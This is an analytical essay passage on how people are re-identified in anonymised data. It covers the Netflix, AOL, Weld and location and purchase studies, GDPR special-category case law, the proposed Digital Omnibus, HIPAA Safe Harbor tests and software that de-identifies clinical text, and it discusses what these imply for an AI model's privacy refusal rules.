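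These percentages come from simulated attackers who had information taken from the records themselves. In a much smaller test with real outside information, the researchers compared a few dozen public profiles on the film website IMDb with the Netflix data and found two matches. The best record was 28 standard deviations ahead of the second best in one case and 15 in the other, while for nearly all the other profiles the gap was at most 2. Nobody confirmed the two identities, but gaps that large are unlikely to be a coincidence. One person's full Netflix record included strong opinions on political documentaries and films about Jesus, none of which appeared in their public ratings. The researchers inferred the person's politics and guessed at their religion. They also suggested that a low rating for a documentary about fast food might be related to the person's weight, which seems like a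 weak inference.

Netflix's privacy policy treated names, addresses, payment details and phone numbers as personal information, and film ratings as "non-personal". Narayanan and Shmatikov call this division by category a "false dichotomy". In their account, a detail becomes an identifier when an attacker knows it about a particular person, so the same film may identify one subscriber but not another. Two years later they argued more generally that any attribute can identify someone in combination with others. Sweeney likewise says in Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards* that the combination "does not have to be demographics".

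If this is right, which details belong on a list of quasi-identifiers depends on the attacker as well as the data. Some details are still more dangerous than others, since the attack gives more weight to rare films.

### Places, purchases and searches

Location records show the same pattern. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) examined 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people. Each record gave only the hour and the person's rough location, based on a nearby antenna. Four of these points were enough to single out 95% of the people.

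The figure varies with how people use their phones. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that in records from Shenzhen, China, four points singled out nearly 75% of frequent callers, and adding more points raised this only to about 80%. Infrequent callers, who leave fewer traces, made up a much larger share of users in Shenzhen than in the United States.

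Card payments are about as revealing as phone records. In three months of purchases by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops, the shop and day of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of customers. Knowing the approximate price of each purchase made people even easier to single out. Making the records less precise gave only limited protection. With shops grouped into clusters of 350, dates into blocks of 15 days and prices into broad bands, four purchases singled out fewer than 15% of customers, but ten singled out more than 80%.

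This is a problem for any rule that protects people by making each detail vaguer, because the rule usually cannot control how many details an outsider will collect.

Search histories contain an even wider mixture, since people type almost anything into a search box. In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 customers, with a number in place of each name. Within days, reporters from the *New York Times* had traced one of the numbers to a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn and for several people with her own surname. She confirmed that the searches were hers, including many about illnesses. (AI agents have since repeated both this attack and the one on Netflix.)

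A filter could have caught the surname and perhaps the town. But the reporters read one person's searches together, and each search that narrowed down who that person might be helped them interpret the others.

### Unique does not mean identified

Most of these figures measure how many people are unique in a set of records. To name one of those people, an outsider also needs a source that contains the name and the same details, and must be sure that nobody else fits. Critics of the re-identification research say that its most famous results do not account for these requirements.

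Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist, uses the Weld case to argue that a unique match in an incomplete list can be the wrong person. The voter roll used to single out Weld listed only 54,805 people in a city of about 99,000, so an unregistered man could have shared his date of birth and ZIP code. About 174 men of Weld's age lived in that ZIP code. Golle's formula gives a 62% chance that none of the others had the same birthday, and Barth-Jones concludes that a match based on the roll alone had about a 35% chance of being wrong. He calls the mistake of assuming that such a list covers everyone "the myth of the perfect population register".

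The point is sound, but 35% is probably too high. The calculation counts all the other men as possible matches, even the registered ones, whom the roll had already ruled out. Barth-Jones estimates that about 35% of the city's adults were missing from the roll. If that was also true of men of 50, about 61 of them were unlisted, and the chance that at least one shared Weld's birthday was about 15%, which is still too high to call the match certain.

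Barth-Jones thinks the voter roll wasn't needed to identify Weld. Weld had collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, and newspapers reported the hospital, the tests, the diagnosis and the discharge the next day. Anyone could have found his record from those facts. Weld was an unusual target, as Barth-Jones says, since most patients' admissions are not in the news. But this does little to weaken premise 2, because the news reports are also auxiliary information, and most patients have relatives, colleagues or neighbours who know roughly when they were in hospital.

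Hayes replies that critics apply the wrong standard of proof. A court should not convict someone on a 60% match, but if a researcher has promised confidentiality to the subjects of a medical experiment, "even a tentative identification represents a breach of trust." A wrong identification can also do harm, because the person named may have to deny an illness or a debt that belongs to someone else.

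The Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers publish their DNA and medical details, provided a better test because its administrators knew the real names. Sweeney and two colleagues took 579 profiles that gave sex, date of birth and ZIP code. According to Hayes, they matched 130 of them to unique entries in voter lists, and the administrators confirmed that at least 121 of the names were correct. Precision, the share of matches that were correct, was therefore at least 93%, but recall, the share of all 579 people correctly identified, was only about 21%. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, gives a higher total of 241 names, apparently because it includes matches from other public records, and says that 97% were right, counting nicknames as correct.

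These results support half of the objection. Incomplete registers protected most of the volunteers, as Barth-Jones would expect, since far more than 21% of them were probably unique. But the matches the researchers found were seldom false. Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* argues that the study should not count as an indictment of de-identification. That seems fair, because the volunteers had published their full dates of birth, which a careful publisher would have removed.

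People become harder to single out as a dataset grows, but only slowly, so their uniqueness is not just a result of small samples. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* reports that three location points singled out 98% of people in a sample of 100,000 and 93% in a sample of a million, while two points singled out 69% of the million. In 2019, Luc Rocher and two colleagues used a statistical model to estimate from an incomplete dataset how likely a person is to be unique in the whole population. They calculated that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to identify 99.98% of Americans correctly. Few people reveal 15 such facts at once, though a marketing company may well hold that many about a person.

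Finally, the critics argue that real attacks are rare. Barth-Jones cites a 2011 review by Khaled El Emam and colleagues to support the claim that very few people, if any, have suffered harm from a verified re-identification. Like ITIF's similar claim, this one may overlook attackers who kept quiet, but the effort an attack takes surely explains part of why so few cases are known. In 2012, Barth-Jones thought it would be a "wearisome and time-consuming endeavor" to trace every man of about 50 in one ZIP code and check his date of birth.

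The objection is weakest when the person looking already knows the target. A stranger with a list of unnamed records has to rule out everyone else in the country, but a neighbour who knows that someone is a client of the debt charity has to rule out only the other clients. If the charity has 500 clients, that takes about 9 bits of information, and "nurse" and "plays the oboe" together provide more than 16.

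## Sensitive is not the same as identifying: the dispute over the GDPR's special categories

Playing the oboe can identify the charity's client, yet hardly anyone would mind a stranger knowing that they play it. How much harm a detail can do is a separate question from how far it shrinks the anonymity set. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, uses a fixed list of sensitive categories to address harm and an open test of whether someone could identify a person to address identifiability. Since 2022 the EU's highest court has interpreted the list to cover unlisted details from which someone could deduce a listed fact, and some legal scholars think this makes the list unworkable. The broader interpretation also does little against re-identification, because the cases behind it concerned people whose identities were never in doubt.

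### Harm and identification as separate scales

A town of 40,000 adults can show all four combinations. The shares below are rough, and the one for oboists is invented.

| Detail | Harm if it gets out | Share of adults | Adults who fit | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is right-handed | Low | 9 in 10 | 36,000 | 0.2 |
| Has had depression | High | 1 in 10 | 4,000 | 3.3 |
| Plays the oboe | Low | 1 in 2,000 | 20 | 11.0 |
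| Has Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder | High | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 13.3 |

A typical list of sensitive data types includes both illnesses but neither of the other details. A model that follows it will withhold the depression, which would narrow the candidates to 4,000, but disclose the oboe, which narrows them to 20. Withholding the depression is still right, because an employer might hold it against the client.

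Sensitivity and identifiability are not completely independent. People often suffer discrimination because they belong to a minority, and knowing that someone belongs to one leaves fewer people to search. A list written to prevent harm will therefore also remove some identifying details, though mostly by accident.

### A list and a test

Article 9 of the GDPR (General Data Protection Regulation), which has applied since May 2018, lists the special categories of data: racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. An organisation may not process such data unless an exception applies, and "processing" covers almost anything done with data, from collecting it to publishing it. The exceptions include the person's explicit consent and reasons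 of substantial public interest that have a basis in law.

The list omits debts, home addresses and passport numbers, although an AI company would probably want a model to withhold all of them. Special category data therefore includes the charity's note of a client's illness but not its record of what the client owes. Only the entry for biometric data, such as fingerprints, depends on whether the data is used to identify someone.

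The GDPR has no closed list of identifying details. Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an "identified or identifiable" person, and a person can be identifiable indirectly, such as through factors specific to their economic, cultural or social identity. A job and an instrument easily fit that description. Recital 26, one of the explanatory notes that come before the articles and guide courts in reading them, sets the test for whether someone is identifiable. It covers "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person, whether by the organisation that holds the data or by somebody else, taking into account factors such as cost, time and the available technology. In a 2016 case about the internet addresses of people who had visited German government websites, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) added that a means does not count if the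 law forbids it or if it takes so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

Unlike a fixed list, this test adapts as technology changes. If an AI agent can do in minutes the kind of search that Barth-Jones called wearisome in 2012, records that once fell outside the test may now meet it, even though the recital's wording is the same.

The identifiability test in Recital 26 decides whether the GDPR applies to information at all. If it does, an organisation needs a lawful reason to use the information and must use no more than its purpose requires. Article 9 then adds a stricter rule for the special categories. So European law does protect the client's job, town and instrument, as ordinary personal data. A company that bases its refusal rules on Article 9 alone copies the part of the law about harm but leaves out the part about identification.

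### When a harmless fact reveals a listed one

The leading case on deduction is the CJEU's *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022). To fight corruption, Lithuania required the heads of bodies that received public money to declare their private interests, and its ethics commission published most of each declaration online. The commission found that OT had failed to file one, and OT challenged the finding in court. A published declaration would have included the name of the declarant's spouse or partner and any transaction above €3,000 in the past year.

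The commission already had something like a category-based rule, because it left personal identification numbers off its website. But it published the spouses' names. A reader can usually tell a spouse's sex from a first name, and so guess the declarant's sexual orientation. The judges accepted that the published data were not sensitive in themselves, but held that Article 9 still applies when data can reveal a listed fact through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction".

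Article 9 covers data "revealing" religion or political opinions, but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it decides, observed that "concerning" seems to require a more direct link between the data and the trait. On that reading, Article 9 would cover data that lets someone deduce a person's religion, but perhaps not data that lets them deduce the person's sexual orientation. The judges rejected the distinction, partly because the GDPR's definition of health data uses the word "reveal", and partly because a narrow reading would undermine the strong protection lawmakers intended.

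They also considered composition, the way separate disclosures add up when one person can see them all. Combining the published details could give a "particularly detailed picture" of someone's private life, which made the intrusion more serious. They suggested that the commission could publish the relevant interests under a general label such as "spouse, cohabitee or partner", without a name. This makes the data less specific, just as replacing exact ages with ten-year bands does. It works unusually well here because removing one name hides both who the spouse is and what the name reveals about the couple.

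The next case came from Germany, where the competition authority acted in 2019 against Meta, the owner of Facebook, for collecting data on its users' visits to other websites and apps and linking them to their accounts without valid consent. In July 2023 the CJEU held in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* that this counts as processing special categories if the data allow someone to work out a listed fact about the user or anybody else. Opening a page can be enough. It makes no difference whether Meta wanted to know the fact, or even whether the deduction is correct. Meta also could not argue that users had made their visits public, because people who open a website do not intend to publicise the visit.

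The judgment also contains a rule about mixtures. If an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk and can't separate them at the time, one sensitive item is enough to bring the whole set under the prohibition, unless an exception applies. Large sets will nearly always contain one. Suppose 1 page visit in 200 reveals a listed fact and visits are independent. The chance that a history of n visits contains at least one such visit is

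1 − (199/200)^n

which is 39% for 100 visits and more than 99% for 1,000.

*The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case Part 2* criticises the judges for giving little guidance on when browsing data become sensitive and leaving that to the German court. The Advocate General had suggested treating data that look sensitive on their face differently from other data, but the judges did not expressly take this up. The criticism seems fair, because the judgment could leave a company unsure whether a visit to a newspaper article about a political party counts as sensitive data.

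The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), a press summary of the case known as *Lindenapotheke*, gives a partial answer to how certain a deduction about someone's health must be for the underlying data to count as health data. A German pharmacist had been selling medicines on Amazon since 2017, and a competitor asked the courts to stop the sales until customers could consent to the use of their health data. Some of the medicines needed no prescription, so a customer might well have been buying them for a relative. The court held that the customer's name, delivery address and order details are health data even if the medicines are only probably for the customer, and it refused to distinguish between types of medicine. This went against the advice of the Advocate General, who thought such orders support only vague guesses about anyone's health.

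An order for hay-fever tablets therefore gets the same protection as an order for something much more embarrassing. This is slightly odd, because the judges started from what a reader could infer but ended up treating orders for pharmacy-only medicines as another sensitive type of data, however little a particular order reveals. Still, a pharmacist can follow that rule far more easily than an instruction to estimate what each order implies.

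Outside pharmacies, the lack of a minimum probability matters a good deal. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and two colleagues predicted personal traits from the pages people had "liked" on Facebook. Given one gay man and one straight man, their model could tell which was which 88% of the time. A program about that good might flag 80% of gay men and, wrongly, 20% of straight men. Suppose that 50 men in a group of 1,000 are gay. The program flags 40 of them, along with 190 of the other 950, so its precision is

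40 ÷ (40 + 190) ≈ 17%

A man whom the program flags is over three times as likely as average to be gay, but he probably isn't. Under the *Meta* ruling, his likes may still be special category data, because the deduction need not be correct. This makes sense because an employer can discriminate just as badly on a wrong guess as on a right one. But if a guess this weak is enough, it is hard to think of many details that would not qualify.

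### Identifiable to whom?

These three cases are about attribute inference, and the people in them were already identifiable. The Lithuanian declarations contained names, Facebook's users had accounts, and the pharmacy's customers had typed in their addresses. Treating inferred information as sensitive protects such people from others working out their religion or illnesses. It would not help the oboist, because playing the oboe reveals nothing that Article 9 lists.

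The CJEU's *EDPS v SRB* (2025) does concern identification. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, took charge of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017 and invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with a code in place of each commenter's name, and kept the means of matching codes to names. Several people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle data, upheld their complaint, but the General Court, the EU's lower court, sided with the SRB in 2023.

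In September 2025 the CJEU set that judgment aside. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives two of the main holdings. First, the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions. Second, the agency's duty to tell people who would receive their data depends on whether the agency could identify them when it collected the comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could later. The agency knew who had written each comment, so the coding did not release it from that duty.

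The answer could be different for Deloitte. According to Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers*, the judges confirmed that coded information is not automatically personal data "in all cases and for every person". Its status depends on whether the recipient has means reasonably likely to identify the people concerned. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, describes this as a relative approach, since the same file can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another.

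This fits the research on re-identification much better than a list does, because an anonymity set also depends on who is looking. The difficulty is that files get passed on to other people. In a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers, the CJEU held that data can be personal even for a company that cannot identify anyone itself, if it makes the data available to someone who can. An AI company whose model gives strangers details about an unnamed oboist could be in a similar position.

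The relative approach may also matter less as AI agents spread. If anyone can pay a small sum to have an agent trace the author of a comment, most recipients are reasonably likely to use that method if one is. Some differences would remain, because a hospital has files that a stranger lacks, and a contract can forbid a consultancy to try. But a detailed free-text comment will probably be anonymous to fewer recipients.

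### The case for judging harm instead

The most prominent critic of sensitive categories is Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University. Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, calls the approach "a dead end". His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Lawmakers have no coherent theory of which data belong on the list, so the categories are arbitrary.
2. Many categories have such blurred edges that they are useless.
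3. With large datasets and machine learning, most ordinary data support inferences about sensitive facts.
4. Many privacy laws treat data that support such inferences as sensitive.
5. Nearly all personal data can therefore be sensitive, and most organisations are breaking the law.
6. The nature of the data alone cannot settle how strictly the law should treat them, so protection should depend on the harm and risk of collecting, using and passing them on.

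The European list is arbitrary in places. It includes trade union membership but not debt, although a landlord who learns of someone's debts may well refuse to rent to them. Arbitrariness alone isn't a strong objection, since a speed limit of 50 is also arbitrary, and drivers are better off with it than with an instruction to avoid dangerous speeds. The objection is stronger when a list leaves out serious harms altogether, as this one does.

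The claim about inference had earlier supporters. In their 2016 essay *What If Everything Reveals Everything?*, Paul Ohm and Scott Peppet asked what would happen to privacy laws that cover only particular kinds of information, such as medical or credit records, if analysts could work out any fact from any other. Judging by the Facebook figures, most data probably do shift the odds of some sensitive fact being true, but a shift from 5% to 17% is far from revealing that fact.

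Solove's account of what the law now counts as sensitive is well supported, at least in Europe after *OT* and *Lindenapotheke*. In a post for TeachPrivacy, his training company, he notes that American states are moving in the same direction and gives Washington's My Health My Data Act as an example.

The step from there to nearly all data being sensitive is weaker. It follows only if very weak inferences count, and Solove himself says "arguably" here. A court could require that a deduction be fairly reliable, and could also ask what the organisation is trying to find out. In *The Difficulty of Defining Sensitive Data* (2021), Paul Quinn and Gianclaudio Malgieri favour a similar approach, with a definition based mainly on the purpose of the processing and context as a backstop. Under that definition, a shop that records orders of folic acid just to deliver them would mostly not be processing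 sensitive data, but an advertiser who used the same orders to find pregnant women would be.

The *Meta* ruling is an obstacle to this idea in Europe, because under it an organisation's aim makes no difference. Purpose is also hard to prove, and it can change after a company has collected the data. Still, a purpose test would keep the list of special categories from expanding to cover all personal data, which Solove considers more or less unavoidable.

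Muge Fazlioglu's *Beyond the Nature of Data* (2019), which compares European and American law, comes closer to Solove's conclusion. It argues that protection should depend on context as well as the nature of the information. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt would instead regulate the inferences drawn from data, through a right to reasonable inferences.

A rule based on harm and risk could in principle cover the oboist, because someone applying it would have to consider what might happen if the charity's model mentioned the oboe. A list of sensitive categories doesn't require this. It would be harder to estimate the size of the anonymity set and judge who is likely to look for the oboist, which the harm-based rule would also require.

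### What a list does better

With a list of special categories, an organisation knows in advance what it may not do. If a job application form has a box for religion, a lawyer can object to it without predicting how anyone will use the answers, and a regulator can act without finding a victim. Under a harm test, someone has to predict the harm, and the company that wants the data usually makes the first prediction.

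In American courts, the right to sue can depend on what judges regard as harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that 6,332 of them had suffered no concrete harm and could not sue for damages, because the agency had not sent their reports to anyone during the period in question. The case was about who may sue, so it does not show that regulators would be equally strict about what counts as harm. But many people would consider a false terrorism alert in a credit file a serious risk in itself.

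The European categories also match fairly closely the grounds on which governments and employers have persecuted people: race, religion, politics, union membership and sexuality. Such discrimination is hard to prove in individual cases because rejected applicants seldom learn the reason. Keeping the information from employers avoids the need for proof. The list therefore has more of a rationale than Solove allows, although this rationale does not explain why the list omits debts.

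Solove's best reply is that a list which includes every possible inference is no longer predictable. That seems right. A plain list is easy to follow but also easy to get round by using a substitute, such as a surname in place of ethnic origin. Adding inferences makes the list harder to get round, but then nobody can say exactly what it covers. Lawmakers can use both lists and risk, as the GDPR already does. Article 35 requires organisations to assess the likely effects of any processing that poses a high risk to people, and large-scale use of special categories is one of the situations that trigger this duty.

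### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including its identification test and Article 9, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Revisions to GDPR and Other Digital Rules* describes the package as an attempt to cut paperwork and make the law more certain for businesses.

Millendorf explains in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation* that the Commission would add three sentences to the definition of personal data. Under these, information would not be personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. It would not be personal for an organisation that itself has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person. Nor would it become personal for that organisation just because a later recipient might have such means.

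The first two sentences mostly restate *EDPS v SRB*. The last one goes further and seems hard to square with the ruling on vehicle identification numbers. It also matters most for re-identification, because the danger often comes from a later recipient of the data, such as the volunteer with the concert programme.

A leaked draft would have limited most of Article 9's special categories to data that directly reveal a listed fact, which would have undone much of *OT*. The Commission dropped this change from the published proposal, which kept the list as it was and added exceptions, including one for developing and operating AI systems. Under that exception, developers would have to take steps to avoid collecting special category data and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to stop the system from using the data in its outputs or disclosing them to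 others. In practice this would make something like a refusal rule or an output filter a legal condition for keeping the data. The condition would apply only to the special categories, though, so a filter that met it could still release other identifying details, such as the oboe.

IAPP's *EU member states leaked digital omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reported that the Council, where member states negotiate, had removed the new definition in a draft dated 20 February 2026. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that the Council's latest text, from 21 May, still omitted the definition and that the GDPR proposals had not left the Council. Truth on the Market had complained earlier that regulators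 had turned the GDPR into a "law of everything", which is similar to Solove's worry about sensitive data.

The relative approach would remain even if the three sentences were dropped, because *EDPS v SRB* would still bind the courts. Judges would then decide the question of later recipients.

### From the law to a model's refusals

The idea that identifiability depends on the recipient applies to AI models as much as to consultancies, but it is hard for a model to use. The SRB knew that Deloitte was the recipient and could put conditions in a contract. A model usually doesn't know whether the user is a stranger or the client's neighbour, and OpenAI even instructs its models not to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

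A refusal affects only the exchange in which it happens, while a law can also govern what happens after a disclosure. Under the GDPR, an organisation that collects data for one purpose may not use them for an incompatible one, so the charity could not lawfully let a volunteer look through its files out of curiosity. If an employer bought the client's details, the client could demand to see them and have a regulator order their deletion. The law also has gaps, including an exemption for purely personal or household activities, which may cover some nosy neighbours.

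A refusal has the advantage of being faster than a court ruling. The pharmacist in *Lindenapotheke* had been selling on Amazon for seven years when the CJEU ruled, whereas a model can withhold an address before anyone has seen it. A model also has to respond immediately and with little information. That is a reason to give it rules that are easy to apply, so the case for plain lists is probably stronger for models than for statutes.

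Reading the list of sensitive data types broadly also has worse consequences in a model's refusal rules than in law. When the CJEU decided that medicine orders were health data, the pharmacist had to inform customers and ask for their explicit consent, but could keep selling to those who gave it. A model usually cannot ask for consent from the person it is being asked about, so treating a detail as sensitive often means refusing to answer. Under the reasoning in *OT*, the name of a government minister's husband can be special category data, because it can reveal the minister's sexual orientation. A newspaper can print the name under the exemptions for journalism, or because the couple announced their wedding. A model that adopted the Court's reading without such exceptions would have to refuse to say who anyone had married.

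## What a list of identifiers can achieve

Premise 3 holds that no list can cover every identifying detail without blocking most ordinary talk about people. A list written to prevent identification is a fairer test of this than the special categories, which exist to prevent harm. The best-known such list is in HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The list seems to work well on tables with few columns, but it does worse on wide tables and on doctors' notes, which are closer to what an AI model reads and writes.

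### Two routes through HIPAA

HIPAA restricts what hospitals, insurers and their contractors may do with health information that could identify a patient. The restrictions end once an organisation has de-identified the information, which it may then publish or sell. Guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains the two ways to de-identify information, Safe Harbor and Expert Determination.

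Under Safe Harbor, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier. Most are direct identifiers, such as names, phone numbers, medical record numbers, fingerprints and full-face photographs. But the list also covers dates and places, the quasi-identifiers used to re-identify Governor Weld. The hospital may keep the year of a birth or admission but not the day or month, and it must group all patients aged 90 or over together. It must remove any location smaller than a state, except that it may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover.

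These limits keep anonymity sets large. If the smallest permitted area has 20,000 residents, spread evenly over two sexes and 90 years of birth, the number of people who share each combination is

20,000 ÷ (2 × 90) ≈ 111

HHS cites an estimate that sex, year of birth and three-digit ZIP code single out 0.04% of US residents. Golle put the share at 63% for sex, full birth date and five-digit ZIP code.

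The last of the 18 items is a catch-all that covers "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". Safe Harbor also requires that the hospital have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. In one of HHS's examples, a record gives a patient's occupation as former president of the state university. In another, a patient has given birth to an unusually large number of babies and the press has reported it. The hospital has to deal with both, although neither occupations nor births are on the list. The people who wrote the list evidently did not expect it to cover every identifying detail, which supports premise 3.

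However, the condition is narrow because it requires "clear and direct knowledge". A hospital does not have this merely because its staff have read studies of re-identification, and HHS does not expect hospitals to presume that every recipient has a researcher's skills. That position was more reasonable before anyone could have an AI agent do the re-identification.

Expert Determination relies on someone with statistical expertise instead of a list. The expert must find, and document, that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small", even if the recipient combines the data with other reasonably available information. The documentation must include the analysis behind the finding. HHS sets no maximum risk, but it suggests asking whether a detail stays the same over time, whether outsiders can find it next to a name, and how few people share it. A blood sugar reading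 may be unique, but it soon changes, and few people outside healthcare have a list of names and readings. A date of birth never changes and appears in many public records.

The expert can also consider what auxiliary information costs. HHS notes that the voter list was free in North Carolina but cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same table could be riskier in North Carolina. An expert who approves two versions of a dataset, one with exact places and vague ages and the other with vague places and exact ages, must also check that nobody can join them. This inference-based protection has existed in American law for more than 20 years alongside Safe Harbor, a category-based rule that a hospital can follow without a statistician.

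### Why some attacks find so few people

HHS commissioned two researchers, Kwok and Lafky, to test Safe Harbor. According to *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*, they compared 15,000 de-identified admission records from a regional hospital with a marketing file of 30,000 records. They found 20 apparent matches, of which two were correct, so recall was about 0.013% and precision was 10%.

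This is the best result for lists, and it looks even better compared with the results of other attacks. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) found 14 attacks, with an average success rate of 26%. Only two were on data whose owner had followed a recognised standard for de-identification, and of those only Kwok and Lafky's was on health data. The files behind the Weld, AOL and Netflix cases would all have failed Safe Harbor. Many famous failures of de-identification therefore involved data to which nobody had applied a good list.

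That defence works for Weld but not for Netflix. El Emam and colleagues point out that the Netflix release contained dates, which Safe Harbor forbids. But Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack also worked on most subscribers without dates, so deleting them would not have prevented it. El Emam and colleagues also call the evidence insufficient to judge de-identification, since it includes only one test of Safe Harbor.

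*Risks to Patient Privacy* gives a cleaner comparison, because it used the same hospital data before and after applying the list. The researchers matched news stories about named people to hospital records from two states. When they edited the records to meet the Safe Harbor standard, the share of people they could match fell from 28.3% to 3.2% in Maine and from 34% to 10.6% in Vermont. The list prevented most of the matches, but Vermont's remaining rate of about one in ten is still high.

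### Why another attack found a quarter

Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues tested the list in *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data* (2017), using data from a study of pollution in 50 Californian homes. HIPAA did not apply to the study, but its researchers wanted to share their data and wondered whether Safe Harbor would protect the participants. Four of the team, who had access to the names, edited the data to meet that standard. The other two, who did not know the names, tried to re-identify the participants, and the first four then checked the results.

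1. The attackers worked out which community each home was in. The file gave no locations, but earlier papers about the study had named the places and published summary figures, including outdoor levels of a pollutant called fluoranthene. The readings in the file helped to separate the ten homes in rural Bolinas from the 40 in the city of Richmond. Whether participants owned or rented then separated Richmond's two neighbourhoods, Atchison Village and Liberty Village.
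2. They bought the property tax file for Atchison Village for $35. By matching bedrooms, bathrooms and floor area, they got a set of possible addresses for each record.
3. They used a data broker, a company that sells personal information, to find out who had lived at those addresses. They then compared the residents' year of birth, sex, ethnicity and approximate moving date with the record.

When the data included exact years of birth, which Safe Harbor allows, the attackers proposed a single name for 11 of the 32 participants in Atchison Village and were right about eight (73% precision, 25% recall). For 15 of the 32, they had the right name on a shortlist of four or fewer.

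When the file gave birth years only in bands of 10 or 20 years, they correctly named just one person. A rough calculation shows why the exact year mattered so much. Residents' birth years had a standard deviation of 19 years. If the years follow a bell curve, an exact year supplies about 6.3 bits of information on average, whereas four bands can supply at most 2, so using bands leaves roughly 20 times as many candidates.

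The attack produced no reliable identifications in the other two communities, even with exact years. Liberty Village consisted of similar rented homes whose tenants moved often. Homes in Bolinas varied much more, but the attackers' property details were about ten years out of date, and their list of residents included only five of the ten participants. The success rate ranged from zero to 25% with the same attackers, questionnaire and list of identifiers. The safety of such a list therefore varies greatly with the data outsiders can buy.

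Sweeney and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and earlier ones mainly to the columns. Earlier studies relied on demographic details, but the pollution survey had 256 columns, and the attackers used 18 fields, including floor area and numbers of rooms. The attackers' outside sources were also unusually good. The tax file covered every home in Atchison Village, whereas Kwok and Lafky's marketing file may have left out most of the hospital's patients. The attackers also had to search only three communities, with about 3,000 adults in total, because the study's papers had named the places. A small rural hospital that published a file under its own name could narrow the search in the same way, since readers could guess most patients' ZIP codes.

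Eight people in one neighbourhood are too few to show how often Safe Harbor fails. Deven McGraw, then an official at HHS, told Health Data Management that critics who object to any remaining risk misunderstand the purpose of de-identification. That is fair, but a 25% success rate is far higher than what "very small" ordinarily means.

### Doctors' notes

HHS applies the same list to free text, such as a hospital letter. The hospital must remove a listed identifier wherever it appears, if it is recognisable as one. A note that reads "Newark, NJ" without context may stay, because it could refer to the patient's home or the scene of a car accident. HHS accepts that a doctor's account of a patient's life may make the patient easy to identify, and relies on the actual-knowledge condition to cover such cases.

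Software has become very good at replacing the identifiers on a list. In *The Text Beside the Image*, an October newsletter article about a preprint of the same name, Maier (2026) writes that with enough detectors, replacing identifiers in clinical text "has become very safe". In the preprint, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) ran 13 detectors over each document, including Presidio and six large language models. If any detector flagged a name or certain other identifiers, the software put in a realistic substitute and used the same one each time that name appeared. In 400 German discharge letters, this method missed one of 2,800 mentions of a person, but it also altered about 13% of the words that were not identifiers.

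Maier and colleagues then tested what three attackers could recover. The first compared how often each substitute appeared with a public list of how common real names are, and recovered nobody. The second compared the words around a name with the words around known people in other documents. In a large collection of Enron emails, it ranked the right person first 72% of the time before the names were replaced and 0.9% afterwards, or 3.9% if the attacker could train on examples. The third was a language model that had to pick the right name from a shortlist of ten. On court judgments, replacing the names reduced its accuracy from 99.5% to 11%, close to guessing. On the German letters, none of these attacks did clearly better than chance.

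These are good results against attackers who try to recover a replaced name, but none of the three attacks looks for a real person who fits the rest of the letter. The German letters could not have supported that test, because they were already de-identified when Maier and colleagues got them, and the team inserted new names for the software to remove. An attacker who recognised the real patient from the medical history would have been marked wrong. Comparing the surrounding words found the right person in only 2.7% of cases even before any replacement, so there was little for the software to prevent. The preprint acknowledges that the near-zero figures "describe the corpus more than the protection". The software also left dates in place, which Safe Harbor would not allow.

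A list of identifiers needs thorough enforcement. When Maier and colleagues replaced a word in the emails only if two detectors agreed, the number of names left visible rose from 152 to 1,816, and the attack that compared surrounding words succeeded five times as often.

A system can also score highly because its list of identifiers is short. *Morpheus* (2026), a test of software for Greek medical text, discusses an earlier system that removed 99.2% of identifying characters from 250 German letters. That system looked only for names, dates of birth, patient numbers and addresses. It did not have to find dates of care or the names of institutions, which made up 94% of the identifiers that the Greek software missed.

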